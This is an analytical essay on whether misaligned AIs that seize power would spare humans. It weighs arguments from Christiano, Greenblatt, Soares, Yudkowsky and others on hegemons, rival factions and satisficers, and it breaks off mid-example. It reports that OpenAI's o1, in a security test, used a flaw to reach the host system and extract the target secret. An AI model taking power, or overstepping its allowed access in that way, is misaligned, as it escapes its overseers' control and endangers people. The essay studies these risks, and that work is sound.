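# Whether an AI ruler without rivals would act on weak preferences toward humans

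## The argument from security and the objection to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take effectively all power over the world from humans. Most writing on the subject is about how likely a takeover is and how to stop one. A smaller literature is about what would happen afterwards, including whether the AIs in charge would kill the remaining people or keep them alive, and on what terms. One argument is that AIs still fighting each other could not be gentle with bystanders without putting themselves at risk, whereas an AI that had beaten the rest could. If that is right, people who fail to prevent a takeover should at least hope for a single, secure winner. The objection is that having no enemies would make the winner able to be generous but would not give it a reason to be.

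### Terms

*Misaligned AI* is AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research considers severe cases, in which AIs go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. *Takeover* means that such AIs gain effectively all power over the world. Greenblatt excludes power that AIs buy from humans in deals the AIs then largely honour.

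A *hegemon* is an AI, or a bloc of AIs acting as one, that no other party on Earth can challenge. It is often called a "singleton" in the literature. *Rival factions* are several powerful AIs that compete and have no binding agreement. The distinction depends much less on the number of AIs than on whether they can make and keep a deal. One reader of Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) expects competing AIs to work together against humans even while they fight each other, as colonial powers did, and eventually to negotiate a peace. By the definition above, the factions would then become a hegemon.

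A *weak preference* counts for very little against an agent's other aims, perhaps a millionth or a trillionth as much. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, wrote in a comment under Soares's essay that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year for the whole species. He thinks people would gladly spend far more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

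### The argument

1. Rivalry forces AIs to spend everything they have on winning.
2. An AI without rivals has resources to spare.
3. That AI has some weak preference in favour of humans.
4. An agent with spare resources and such a preference acts on it.
5. So humans do better under a hegemon than among rival factions.

Christiano's comment contains most of this argument, though not laid out in steps. Soares had explained that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them to take the energy in the Sun and the biosphere, and to eliminate a species that had just shown it could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Christiano answered that an AI gains so little by killing humans (a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, at a guess) that even a faint preference about them would decide whether it did, so total indifference was the wrong case to study. He then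 listed the most likely reasons for humans to die anyway, and put conflict between powerful AIs first.

If keeping Earth habitable slows an AI's industrial growth by a couple of days, civilisation as a whole loses almost nothing, because nearly all the resources it could ever reach will still be there afterwards. But an AI racing an equal could lose most of those resources to its rival because of the same delay. An AI with rivals therefore has a reason to wreck the human habitat, or to seize what humans live on, for an advantage that would hardly matter to one without rivals.

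But "everything" in the first premise is too strong. Greenblatt thinks rivalry defeats a weak preference only if the AIs fail to coordinate and sparing humans would take a substantial fraction of any single AI's resources. If sparing them takes a trivial share of an AI's resources even during a war, the preference might survive. The blogger Raemon is more pessimistic. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) assumes a gentle start, with moderately nice AIs and Earth under special protection, but no dominant coalition. In this scenario, even without a war, AIs that grab resources leave more successors than AIs that hold back, and most biological humans die or die out within something like 10 to 80 years.

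There is less dispute about whether a secure AI could easily spare humanity. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), argues that an AI with a strong enough advantage over humanity could guarantee its own survival with few resources, even including those needed to guard against any dangers humans might pose. Soares is less sure about the guarding. An AI with no rival today might worry that the people it spared would build one, and Soares thinks it would find dismantling them easier than watching them forever. Christiano calls the resources needed to watch them a rounding error for a very powerful AI. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, Christiano argues, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and be all but certain that humans would never seriously inconvenience it. Christiano's argument seems the stronger one for an AI that already rules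 without rivals. But Christiano grants that a weak AI halfway through a takeover may kill a great many people because it has no other way to be sure they won't threaten it.

The fourth premise is nearly a truism, but it could fail in two ways. An AI that cares slightly about humans might still not wait for them if it is so impatient that a month's delay is a heavy loss. It might also never get round to acting on its preference. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. He adds that an AI could have the same failing, though he finds this unlikely in an AI busy with a vast industrial expansion.

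The conclusion is only that one terrible situation is better than another, which could be true even if most people died in both.

### Means and motive

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) gives the bluntest version of the main objection, that an AI could easily spare Earth without wanting to. He imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in solar collectors. Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18. Arnault could certainly spare the money, but a stranger who asks for it will not get it. Yudkowsky adds that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", but whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on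 his wealth.

This analogy was aimed at a claim popular among enthusiasts for faster AI development, that the size of the solar system will keep humans safe. That claim leaves out the AI's preferences. The five-step argument includes them, so the analogy does not refute it, but it does show that the argument depends on the AI wanting to spare humans. Removing an AI's rivals reduces what it gives up by sparing humans without making it want to spare them more. If it gives humans no weight, it will not make even a tiny sacrifice for them. Greenblatt, who is fairly hopeful about survival, agrees that AIs with effectively all power would let everyone die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, if they did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to protect them. Humans would then fare as badly under a hegemon as among factions, and the argument's conclusion would fail.

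Freedom from rivals also lets an AI act on weak preferences that are bad for humans. Christiano argues that when so few resources are involved, tiny preferences will settle the outcome, whether they are for or against human survival. An AI without rivals could act on a faint dislike of people, or a faint wish to turn Earth, rather than some other planet, into a datacenter, while an AI fighting for its life might not. So the third premise must mean that the AI's preferences favour humans on balance, after counting everything else it wants to do with them or their planet. This is a much stronger claim than that it has "some" preference for them.

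Yudkowsky also argues from the other direction. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. He asks why the solar system would even need to be large if engineers could make an AI care about people.

I think most defenders would have to answer that abundance matters only for an AI that cares a little about humans, because one that cares a lot will make large sacrifices for them anyway and one that does not care will make none.

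Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of long-run resources, and he thinks a preference stronger than about a thousandth would probably prevail even in bad conditions such as an industrial race. On those numbers, security could determine whether an AI acts on a preference between a billionth and a thousandth, a range that spans a factor of a million. But a misaligned AI's lack of rivals is not evidence of whether its preferences would fall in that range.

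### A preference for something other than people

The second objection grants that the AI cares a little and acts on it. Soares, replying to Christiano, considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, and he counted that as killing them. He compared this to human conservationists, who might well rework nature to end the suffering of wild animals if they had unlimited power over it. An AI fond of humanity could likewise want to change it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly suggests that even people who love wild places might edit out the parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children.

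Rich people sometimes pay for odd things that benefit others. A reader of Nesov's essay gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who had Apollo 11's rocket engines raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The same reader remarked that the beneficiaries of such gifts don't get to choose them. Humans who hope an AI will leave them a living planet might instead get storage space for their brain scans.

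### Where the four main disputants stand

Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it, and he worries more about wars between AIs than about indifference. Greenblatt largely agrees. He expects small motivations to be present and sufficient more often than not, but considers an uncoordinated race among AIs one of the main exceptions.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He also doubts that AIs will fight over resources for long, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He therefore expects something close to the secure hegemon the argument describes, but does not find this reassuring. Yudkowsky similarly argues that superintelligences that do not care about people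 will not give up even a sliver of sunlight for them, and that current methods cannot make them care.

None of the four recommends relying on an AI's mercy. Greenblatt expects that even a takeover that spares humanity would leave it disempowered and the future much less good, and in the discussion under Soares's essay he called it "totally insane" to depend on the AIs' restraint. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere. Soares wants developers to aim for AI that really cares about people, and thinks they are not on track to build it. Christiano wrote in 2023 that the chance of billions of deaths was unacceptable whether it was 10% or 90%, and has since grown more worried about the near term. On joining OpenAI's nonprofit board, Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry was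 not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Two months later he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

### Survival, welfare and control

Another reader of Soares's essay said they were unsure whether people use "doom" to mean that everyone dies or just that the outcome is bad in some way. This confusion is common, and it helps to ask separately whether humans survive, whether they live well, and whether they keep a say over the future.

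The same forecast can give different numbers of survivors, depending on what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, but not if they agree to have their brains scanned and run as software. People could also survive without living well. An AI with only a very small motivation to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter.

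Humans could lose control of their future and still survive in comfort. Nesov thinks the likely result of the present course is permanent disempowerment, in which humans live on, perhaps very comfortably, but can never have more than a sliver of the roughly four billion galaxies that Earth's descendants could reach. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that as a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the surviving humans are happy, though they think happy survivors are unlikely too. One of Soares's critics objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who owns distant galaxies. That may well be true of most people, but it doesn't answer Soares's claim about the loss of those galaxies.

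After a takeover, AIs by definition hold effectively all power, so the argument from security can only mean that humans "do better" under a hegemon in survival and welfare. A reason to expect humans to survive is not yet a reason to expect them to live well. A hegemon may even be worse for human control than an AI with rivals. Greenblatt mentions that AIs still gaining power might spare people in order to keep human allies. An AI that nobody can challenge has no use for allies, and nobody could force it to give back any control.

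## What slack is and why it is not a motive

*Slack* means resources or freedom of action beyond what an agent needs to survive and keep its position. The argument from security assumes that a hegemon has plenty of it. But people use the word for at least three different things, and beating every rival does not bring all of them.

### Three meanings of slack

The simplest kind of slack is *spare resources*. An AI at war puts energy, materials and computing power into weapons, defences and growing faster than its enemies. Once the enemies are gone, it can use most of those resources for something else.

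Another is *relaxed selection*. Competition weeds out agents that devote many resources to anything other than competing, so an agent with no competitors can keep habits that would otherwise destroy it. In *Studies On Slack*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals on which an eye has three parts that must evolve in order. The eye is useless until it is complete, and each part makes an animal need 1% more food. Under intense competition, animals with only the first part always lose to their eyeless neighbours, so eyes never evolve. Under weaker competition, some of these animals last long enough to have descendants with the second part and then the third. Alexander adds that without any competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread.

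Similarly, an AI ruler without rivals can keep caring about humans if it already does, but the absence of rivals would not make an indifferent AI start caring. How quickly rivalry would erode existing concern is a separate question.

Slack can also mean *idle resources*, which their owner has no further use for. A maximiser, an agent that always prefers more of what it values, has none, even after it has defeated every rival. When it stops powering its defences, it uses the energy for the next thing it wants, such as running more computers if it values computation. People who say that an AI "won't need" Earth usually have idle resources in mind, but a maximiser gives up something by leaving Earth alone, however much it owns.

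That is true of maximisers by definition, but not of every agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if an agent gains new options, keeps all its old ones and gives up nothing in exchange, the expected value of its best plan cannot fall. But the extra options may be worth nothing. An AI that only wants to solve one puzzle has little use for a second star once it is sure of the answer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses a sceptic who thinks that extreme amounts of power generally serve a goal no better than moderate amounts, and replies that they do serve many open-ended goals better. Both claims could be true, because they concern different goals.

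A hegemon by definition has no challengers on Earth, but it might still have no resources to spare. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes an AI that wants to protect something until the end of time and so keeps building defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years later. It would never finish, though it could probably give up a tiny fraction of its defences at very little risk.

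### Tastes that competition makes expensive

Economists have their own version of the claim that protection from competition lets agents act on weak preferences. It began with Gary Becker's work in the 1950s on employers with a "taste for discrimination", who will give up income to avoid hiring people from some group. In the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker measures the strength of such a taste by how much a person will give up for it. By this measure, an agent with a weak preference will give up very little for it.

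Becker argued that competition would drive discrimination out of the market in the long run because employers who indulge a taste for discrimination forgo profits, as Black (1999) explains in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*. Becker's later encyclopedia entry says more cautiously that competition often softens the effects of prejudice, but that discrimination has sometimes flourished in competitive economies too. The theory also covers favouritism, which is a better parallel to an AI that mildly favours humans. Another entry, *Discrimination, Taste For*, calls this "nepotism" and defines it as giving up income to stay close to a group one likes.

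Becker's data suggested that monopolies discriminated against black workers more often than competitive firms did. According to Essential Scholars (2023), Becker did not find this puzzling, but Alchian and Kessel did. In *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Pecuniary Gain* (1962), they pointed out that a monopolist who discriminates loses money just as a competitive employer does. If the monopolist also runs the firm badly, someone who cares more about profit can buy it. So it was not obvious why monopolies would discriminate more.

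Their answer was that governments limit monopoly profits, by regulating them or by threatening to break up firms that earn too much. Once a firm reaches the limit, its owners cannot take home another dollar, so they lose nothing by spending that dollar on thick rugs, agreeable colleagues or an all-white staff. Becker, in a comment printed with the paper, imagined a firm that could earn $10 a year but may keep only $5. It might turn the other $5 into perks worth $3 to its owners. Alchian and Kessel also expected monopolies to give more to education, science and charity than competitive firms, "because they cost monopolists less".

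Their only statistical evidence was a survey of 352 Harvard Business School graduates. Jews made up 36% of the sample but less than 18% of the 74 graduates in two sectors that Alchian and Kessel classed as relatively monopolised. That fits the theory, but it could also reflect a tradition of exclusion in banking and insurance unrelated to limits on profit.

In both accounts, the taste exists before the protection. The Open University's *Economics explains discrimination in the labour market* notes that Becker's model assumes the prejudice and does not explain it. Becker himself doubted that economists would be much help in explaining how prejudices form. Alchian and Kessel wrote that the "terms of trade" between money and other satisfactions matter, not any difference in taste between monopolists and competitive firms. A monopolist who dislikes thick rugs will not buy them just because they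 have become cheap.

The comparison with a hegemon is weaker than it first appears, because nobody limits what a hegemon can keep. Alchian and Kessel's monopolists are generous with money that a profit limit would have stopped them from keeping, and the effect disappears when a firm's profits fall below the limit. A hegemon could have kept whatever it leaves for humans. A passing example in the same paper fits it better. The singer Bing Crosby had a monopoly on his own talent, and no investor could buy that monopoly and run it for more profit. Standard theory therefore allowed that someone like Crosby might pursue money less effectively than a competitive firm. Similarly, nobody can buy out a hegemon or bankrupt it for indulging a taste, but it still gives up all the resources that the indulgence uses.

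### Arnault's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky makes the same point without economics by comparing Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. An AI that left a gap in its shell of solar collectors would have slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it will close the gap unless it cares about something on Earth that needs sunlight. The argument works for any loss above zero. Yudkowsky claims only that a powerful mind will not give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, and he does not deny that Arnault has done some good.

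Spending at random would not help either. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another until his $170 billion ran out, he would pay for a little over two billion things. There are far more than two billion possible ways to spend $77, so any particular stranger would probably still get nothing.

Yudkowsky compares humans buying their sunlight to getting $77 from Arnault for an Oreo, which only works if he can't find a cheaper one. Some people appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which assumes that both trading countries go on existing. Under this law, both can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns saves the more productive country one hour of labour out of 26 and the other country five out of 50. The calculation does not compare trading with a neighbour to taking the neighbour's land. Horses could still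 work after cars arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay, and owners could send them to the glue factory.

The difference between people who want to keep their own sunlight and a stranger who asks for cash would save someone only if the AI cared about it. Many human owners would feel that difference, so the comparison may seem unfair, but this objection also depends on the AI's preferences.

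The argument refutes only the claim that abundance alone will protect humans. Yudkowsky writes that whether developers could make an AI want humans to live is "a different and longer argument". He also complains that his opponents keep changing the subject: when he explains why a large solar system won't save humans, they say the AI will love humans as parents love their children, and when he explains why the AI won't, they go back to the solar system. That complaint is fair against anyone who uses each claim to avoid defending the other. Defenders of the argument from security openly rely on both claims, which is legitimate, but they then need separate evidence that the AI cares about humans.

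### An AI that stops at enough

The most disputable part of Yudkowsky's argument is its premise that the AI wants all of the Sun's energy. He acknowledges that his story assumes at least one superintelligence will take all the sunlight, when each might take a few gigawatts and stop. A winning AI that wanted only that much would have idle resources.

John Hicks made a similar argument about monopolists in 1935, in a remark that Alchian and Kessel quote: "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He reasoned that close to the most profitable level of output, small changes in output barely affect profit, so a monopolist who dislikes effort won't bother to find the exact maximum. A hegemon that disliked effort might likewise not bother with the last sliver of the Sun. But the dislike of effort has to be there already, because it is another preference that monopoly does not create.

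Yudkowsky's main reply is about which AIs will exist. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. Developers want AIs that solve hard problems, and training them to do so also makes them persistent. The essay's example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a piece of software that had failed to start. o1 used another flaw in the test to gain access to the system that ran the software, launched a new copy and made it print the secret text that o1 was supposed to steal.

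Yudkowsky also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which plays to keep every pawn. Engineers could build a version that gives away a pawn or two once its win is certain, but that version would be no simpler to build. Certainty of winning doesn't make Stockfish give up pawns unless somebody programs it to, and the hegemon's situation is similar.

After a takeover there would be no developer left to replace an easy-going AI with a keener one. But the AI in charge would have been ambitious enough to take over the world, unlike the one in the woods. An AI might still seize power only to make itself safe, and then relax.

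The supplement on satisfying AIs argues that an AI with many different goals is unlikely to run out of uses for resources. A person needs only so much oxygen, but their wish to improve the world may have no limit, in which case they can always use more. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single goal without a limit is enough to make an AI want everything within reach. Even a goal with a limit might have this effect. An AI that only wanted to paint one car red could keep using energy to make extra sure the car was red, and then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. This is a good reason to expect an AI to find some use for Earth, but a much weaker reason to expect it to value that use highly. A tiny gain in certainty about the car's colour might be worth less to it than even a faint concern for humans.

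Some AIs might have wants that are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) gives the example of an AI that just wants a high score from whatever grades its work, and compares this to human hunger. It proposes that developers satisfy such wants as long as they do not catch the AI behaving dangerously. An AI with no other unintended wants would then have little reason to attempt a takeover unless it was more confident of succeeding than of its developers continuing to satisfy it. But this restrains an AI only while it depends on its developers, and a hegemon has already taken control and can satisfy its own wants. Redwood Research accepts that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity might take control even if their wants were easy to satisfy.

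An AI with modest wants could also kill everyone as a side effect. It would start on Earth, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the simplest way to reach a few other solar systems is to use up Earth's resources first. An AI that does not care about humans might not bother to find another way, and a lazy one would be even less likely to.

### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

A *satisficer* is an agent that is content with a good enough outcome. Yudkowsky's more technical answer is that satisficing may not last, because building a maximiser is one way to reach such an outcome. A very lazy person who could create a tireless servant might do so, and a lazy AI might likewise build a harder-working successor or rewrite itself.

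The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out this argument in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Let U measure how well things go by the agent's standards, and let E stand for the expected value. Then

E(U, if an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists),

because the maximiser always makes the best available choice and the satisficer sometimes does not. So if a satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its target, but can easily rewrite its own code, its simplest course may be to become a maximiser and let that maximiser carry out the plan.

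A reader called BruceyB supplied an example. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and will offer ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. She can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser, because she would then hold out for ten and raise the average to nine.

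However, the inequality doesn't show that satisficers generally need to rewrite themselves, since an agent that will reach its target anyway has no particular reason to. Other readers objected that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to the agent, it prefers a certain 20 paperclips to a 90% chance of an astronomical number, and it gains nothing by becoming an agent that wants as many as possible. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser, but of something with an upper limit, and the original post warns that such an agent might obsessively count its paperclips. By then the dispute was mostly about the word "satisficer". A more practical worry from the same discussion is that a satisficer might build a maximising helper to gather resources, and the helper might continue after the satisficer had reached its target.

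Researchers have also designed agents that do not maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that starts with a range of acceptable expected results. For each possible action, it shifts that range to fit what the action can achieve, and narrows it if necessary. An agent that starts out as a satisficer, accepting anything above some minimum, can avoid maximisation in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. So an agent need not drift towards maximising, but this one was deliberately designed that way, and a misaligned AI by definition lacks the aims its makers intended.

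In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that even a large international effort to train an AI not to try too hard would produce only "a surface patch". They think that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable for a mind than planning to push only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. They base this prediction on their reading of past research, and it concerns minds nobody has built yet. It is a reason not to count on an easy-going hegemon, but it does not show that one is impossible.

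It is also unclear whether humans should hope for a satisficer. A maximiser takes every improvement it can, so it will act on even a faint concern for humans whenever the gain, by its own standards, is greater than the loss elsewhere. A satisficer with the same faint concern may decide that things are already good enough and not bother to keep its factories away from places where people live.

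## Whether rivalry among AIs wears away weak concern for humans

Rivalry could keep AIs from acting on weak concern for humans in two ways. An AI that cares slightly might risk losing a war or an industrial race if it acted on its concern. Or AIs that care might gradually lose power to AIs that don't, until no AI with any power cares at all. In that second case, the winner of a long struggle would descend from generations of competitors, and the concern might have disappeared before victory made it possible to act on it.

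### The selection argument

Eli Tyre argued in a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether AIs might be "slightly nice" that AIs could gradually lose their concern for humans. Tyre expects the first powerful AIs to build more AIs, which will build more in turn. Some will care a bit more about humans than others, some will be more careful about what they build, and all of them will compete for resources. Those best at seizing resources, and most inclined to build successors that are also good at it, will become more common. After many generations, the AIs will have whatever values were fittest in those early days. Tyre thinks that selection is unlikely to favour caring about humans for their own sake, and that tiny amounts of caring are especially easy to wear away.

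On this view, weak concern for humans saves humanity only if some of the early AIs had it and AIs learned to coordinate before many generations had passed. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate, since they should be able to foresee that ruining shared resources in a race is stupid, but the outcome depends on how much selection happens before they do. Tyre also allows that a single AI might get so far ahead that no other could compete with it, which would make it the hegemon in the argument from security.

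The idea long predates today's AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a society of human minds running as software. Some keep their hobbies and friendships. Others hand over every mental task to whichever specialised program does it best, and never stop working. This second group is more productive, so it multiplies and takes over, even if its members are no longer conscious. Bostrom was worried about losing worthwhile lives, not about AIs' concern for humans, but the same reasoning applies to any trait that uses resources without earning them back.

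A country or company could protect such a trait within its own borders, for example by taxing the tireless workers. But rivals that didn't would outgrow it, and Bostrom writes that selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". Powers that foresaw this might drop their protections long before anyone overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could stop the process, and it would also need to prevent challengers from emerging within it. A hegemon that runs as billions of copies and lets them design their own successors contains a competing population.

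Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out a mathematical version for colonists spreading from star to star. A colony grows at one star for a while and then launches "seeds" towards others, and whoever lands first keeps the new star. For each seed that founds a colony, the number of seeds that reach the next stop is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the colony's resources at launch after fixed costs, C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. If G were greater than 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could accept slower growth in exchange for leaving earlier or flying further, and would pull ahead of the rest. So the edge is stable only when colonists travel at the highest speed that keeps G at 1. Out of all the seeds that a colony launches, just one on average survives to found another colony, and the colonists have sacrificed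 everything else for speed. None of them needs to want this. Colonists with other priorities simply fall behind.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies can act on them freely, that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, and that the process has gone on for a long time. A decade later, Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Tyre's argument also depends on how strong coordination is.

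### How much a small handicap costs

How fast selection removes a trait depends on what the trait costs. Suppose two AIs start out equal and grow exponentially, but one of them diverts a fraction s of its growth to looking after humans. An e-folding is the time it takes the other AI to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After N e-foldings, the indifferent AI has grown by a factor of e^N and the kinder one by e^((1−s)N). The kinder AI's size, as a share of its rival's, is therefore

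e^((1−s)N) / e^N = e^(−sN).

With N = 100, an AI that diverts 10% of its growth ends up at less than 0.01% of its rival's size, compared with 37% for one that diverts 1% and 90% for one that diverts 0.1%. An AI that diverts a billionth of its growth loses a ten-millionth of its relative size.

The reachable universe also doesn't have room for a hundred e-foldings of growth. Growing from humanity's present energy use, roughly 20 terawatts, to the whole output of the Sun takes about 31. Growing from there to the output of four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each takes about 47 more, and the speed of light would make growth slower than exponential long before the end. Selection would therefore run out of time before it had any appreciable effect on a handicap of one billionth.

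Christiano also calls the selection pressure against small amounts of kindness trivial, though he doesn't calculate it. He concludes that whether AIs have any kindness depends on the quirks of how training shapes their minds. But he accepts that training an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would remove its kindness.

Even an AI with a large handicap might be able to keep humans alive. Bostrom distinguishes agents that lose their resources to competitors from agents that keep what they have while their share of the total shrinks. He still considers the shrinking share a disaster, because others use up most of the universe on worthless things, but it could be perfectly acceptable for living humans. An AI with 37% of its rival's wealth, or even a millionth of it, might have plenty to keep Earth going if it could keep what it had. Bostrom doubts that it could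 do so in the long run against competitors determined to take everything.

The more serious problem is that a billionth is a share of everything an AI could ever own, but at the start of a race most of what it can reach is on Earth. Leaving humans their farmland, their air and a tolerable climate could take up a large part of those early resources. Suppose this slows an AI's growth by 30% while its rival goes through its first five e-foldings, growing about 150-fold, and has no effect on growth after that. The kinder AI would end up at e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its rival's size.

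A delay has a similar effect. If factories double in number every month, an AI that waits one month for humans' sake will be half as big as a rival that did not wait, and will stay half as big as long as both grow at the same rate. If factories double every year, waiting a month makes it only about 6% smaller than the rival.

An early handicap does not compound. An AI that falls to 22% of its rival's strength stays at 22%, whereas one that keeps diverting 30% of its growth drops below a thousandth of a percent within 40 e-foldings. So the main danger is probably losing a war in the first few years, when the AI has only a fifth of its rival's strength, rather than gradual selection.

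Preserving a preference may also slow an AI's growth more than acting on it does. An AI that wants its successors to care about humans has to check each one before deploying it, while an AI that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks and build faster. If checking takes up 1% of growth, then after 100 e-foldings the careful AI is 37% of the size of a rival that started equal and skipped the checks, even if it spends nothing on humans. However, an AI that wants paperclips also has to check that its successors want paperclips. Only AIs that don't mind what their successors value would save that 1%, and checking for one more small preference should add very little work for an AI that is already checking.

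### Expanding first and spending later

The researcher Carl Shulman argued that even a goal that takes many resources need not slow an agent down if the agent can wait. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out to colonise the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts have little advantage, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at almost full speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy people.

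In the meantime, their probes need to carry only an instruction. A self-replicating probe already has to carry an AI, star charts and a huge library of engineering knowledge, and Shulman guesses that the extra orders would increase its data by about one part in a billion. They might slow it down by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light years. Uneven gaps between stars and collisions with meteorites would make far more difference.

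The Locusts would still win eventually in an endless universe, but because space is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable, and the race ends before such a small lag matters. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to stop the instruction from mutating as genes do. Hanson replied that the plan would work for colonists patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else and to start using resources for other goals only once they were too far behind the frontier to affect it. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

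Colonisation may also take fewer generations than Hanson's model assumes. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many chances to act. Probes that cross long distances in one go need few generations and limited resources. But the paper adds that long-range settlement is not the fastest strategy, so competition within a civilisation might lead to others.

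Someone made a similar reply to Tyre, arguing that an AI that wants power in the long run, for whatever purpose, will do what it takes to survive in the short run, so selection would not remove it. Tyre agreed that a good strategy can make up for unfit values, but expects the earliest AIs to be short-sighted and inconsistent in roughly the way humans are. Tyre therefore expects selection to act on their values first and on their strategic skill later.

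Shulman's argument about values is convincing, but it offers little comfort to living people. The Eudaimonians lose nothing by waiting billions of years, because the people they want to make happy do not exist yet, but humans on Earth need food and air while the race is going on. An AI that imitated a ruthless rival until it had won would also treat Earth as the rival did. Its concern for humans might last unchanged until after they had all died, unless it had taken along something easy to carry, such as scans of their brains.

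### Where copying a rival fails

Shulman's plan relies on what Christiano later called the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain influence. In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined when this assumption fails. He first distinguished such failures from ordinary wasteful competition, such as an arms race, which leaves everyone worse off.

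A critic of the strategy-stealing assumption has offered a small model of such waste. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one by burning what they have. Each player's share of the new galaxy equals its share of everything burned. If a player owns 0.5 and burns c while its rival burns d, it ends up with

(0.5 − c) + c / (c + d).

Each player does best by burning 0.25, half of what it owns, if the other does the same. They then split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. They could have had nearly 1 each by agreeing to burn almost nothing, and Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced AIs would often make such a deal.

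Deals do not help against an opponent that likes the waste. Carlsmith calls these opponents "locusts", a word he borrowed from Shulman, but his are more extreme and might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would not want to copy them, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and it could not persuade them to stop.

He listed several other ways that good values might handicap an agent. It might refuse to lie or steal, take time to reflect while others act, or have to protect frail biological humans. The last handicap matters most here, because an AI can't copy a rival's neglect of humans and still protect them.

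A *weak* concern for humans avoids much of this. The critic with the galaxy model also described a contest that at most one of two players can win. Both players value winning at 3 and mutual ruin at 0, but A values a victory for B at 2, while B values a victory for A at 0. A moves first, and either player can gamble on its turn, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither gambles or gives up, each has a 50% chance of winning.

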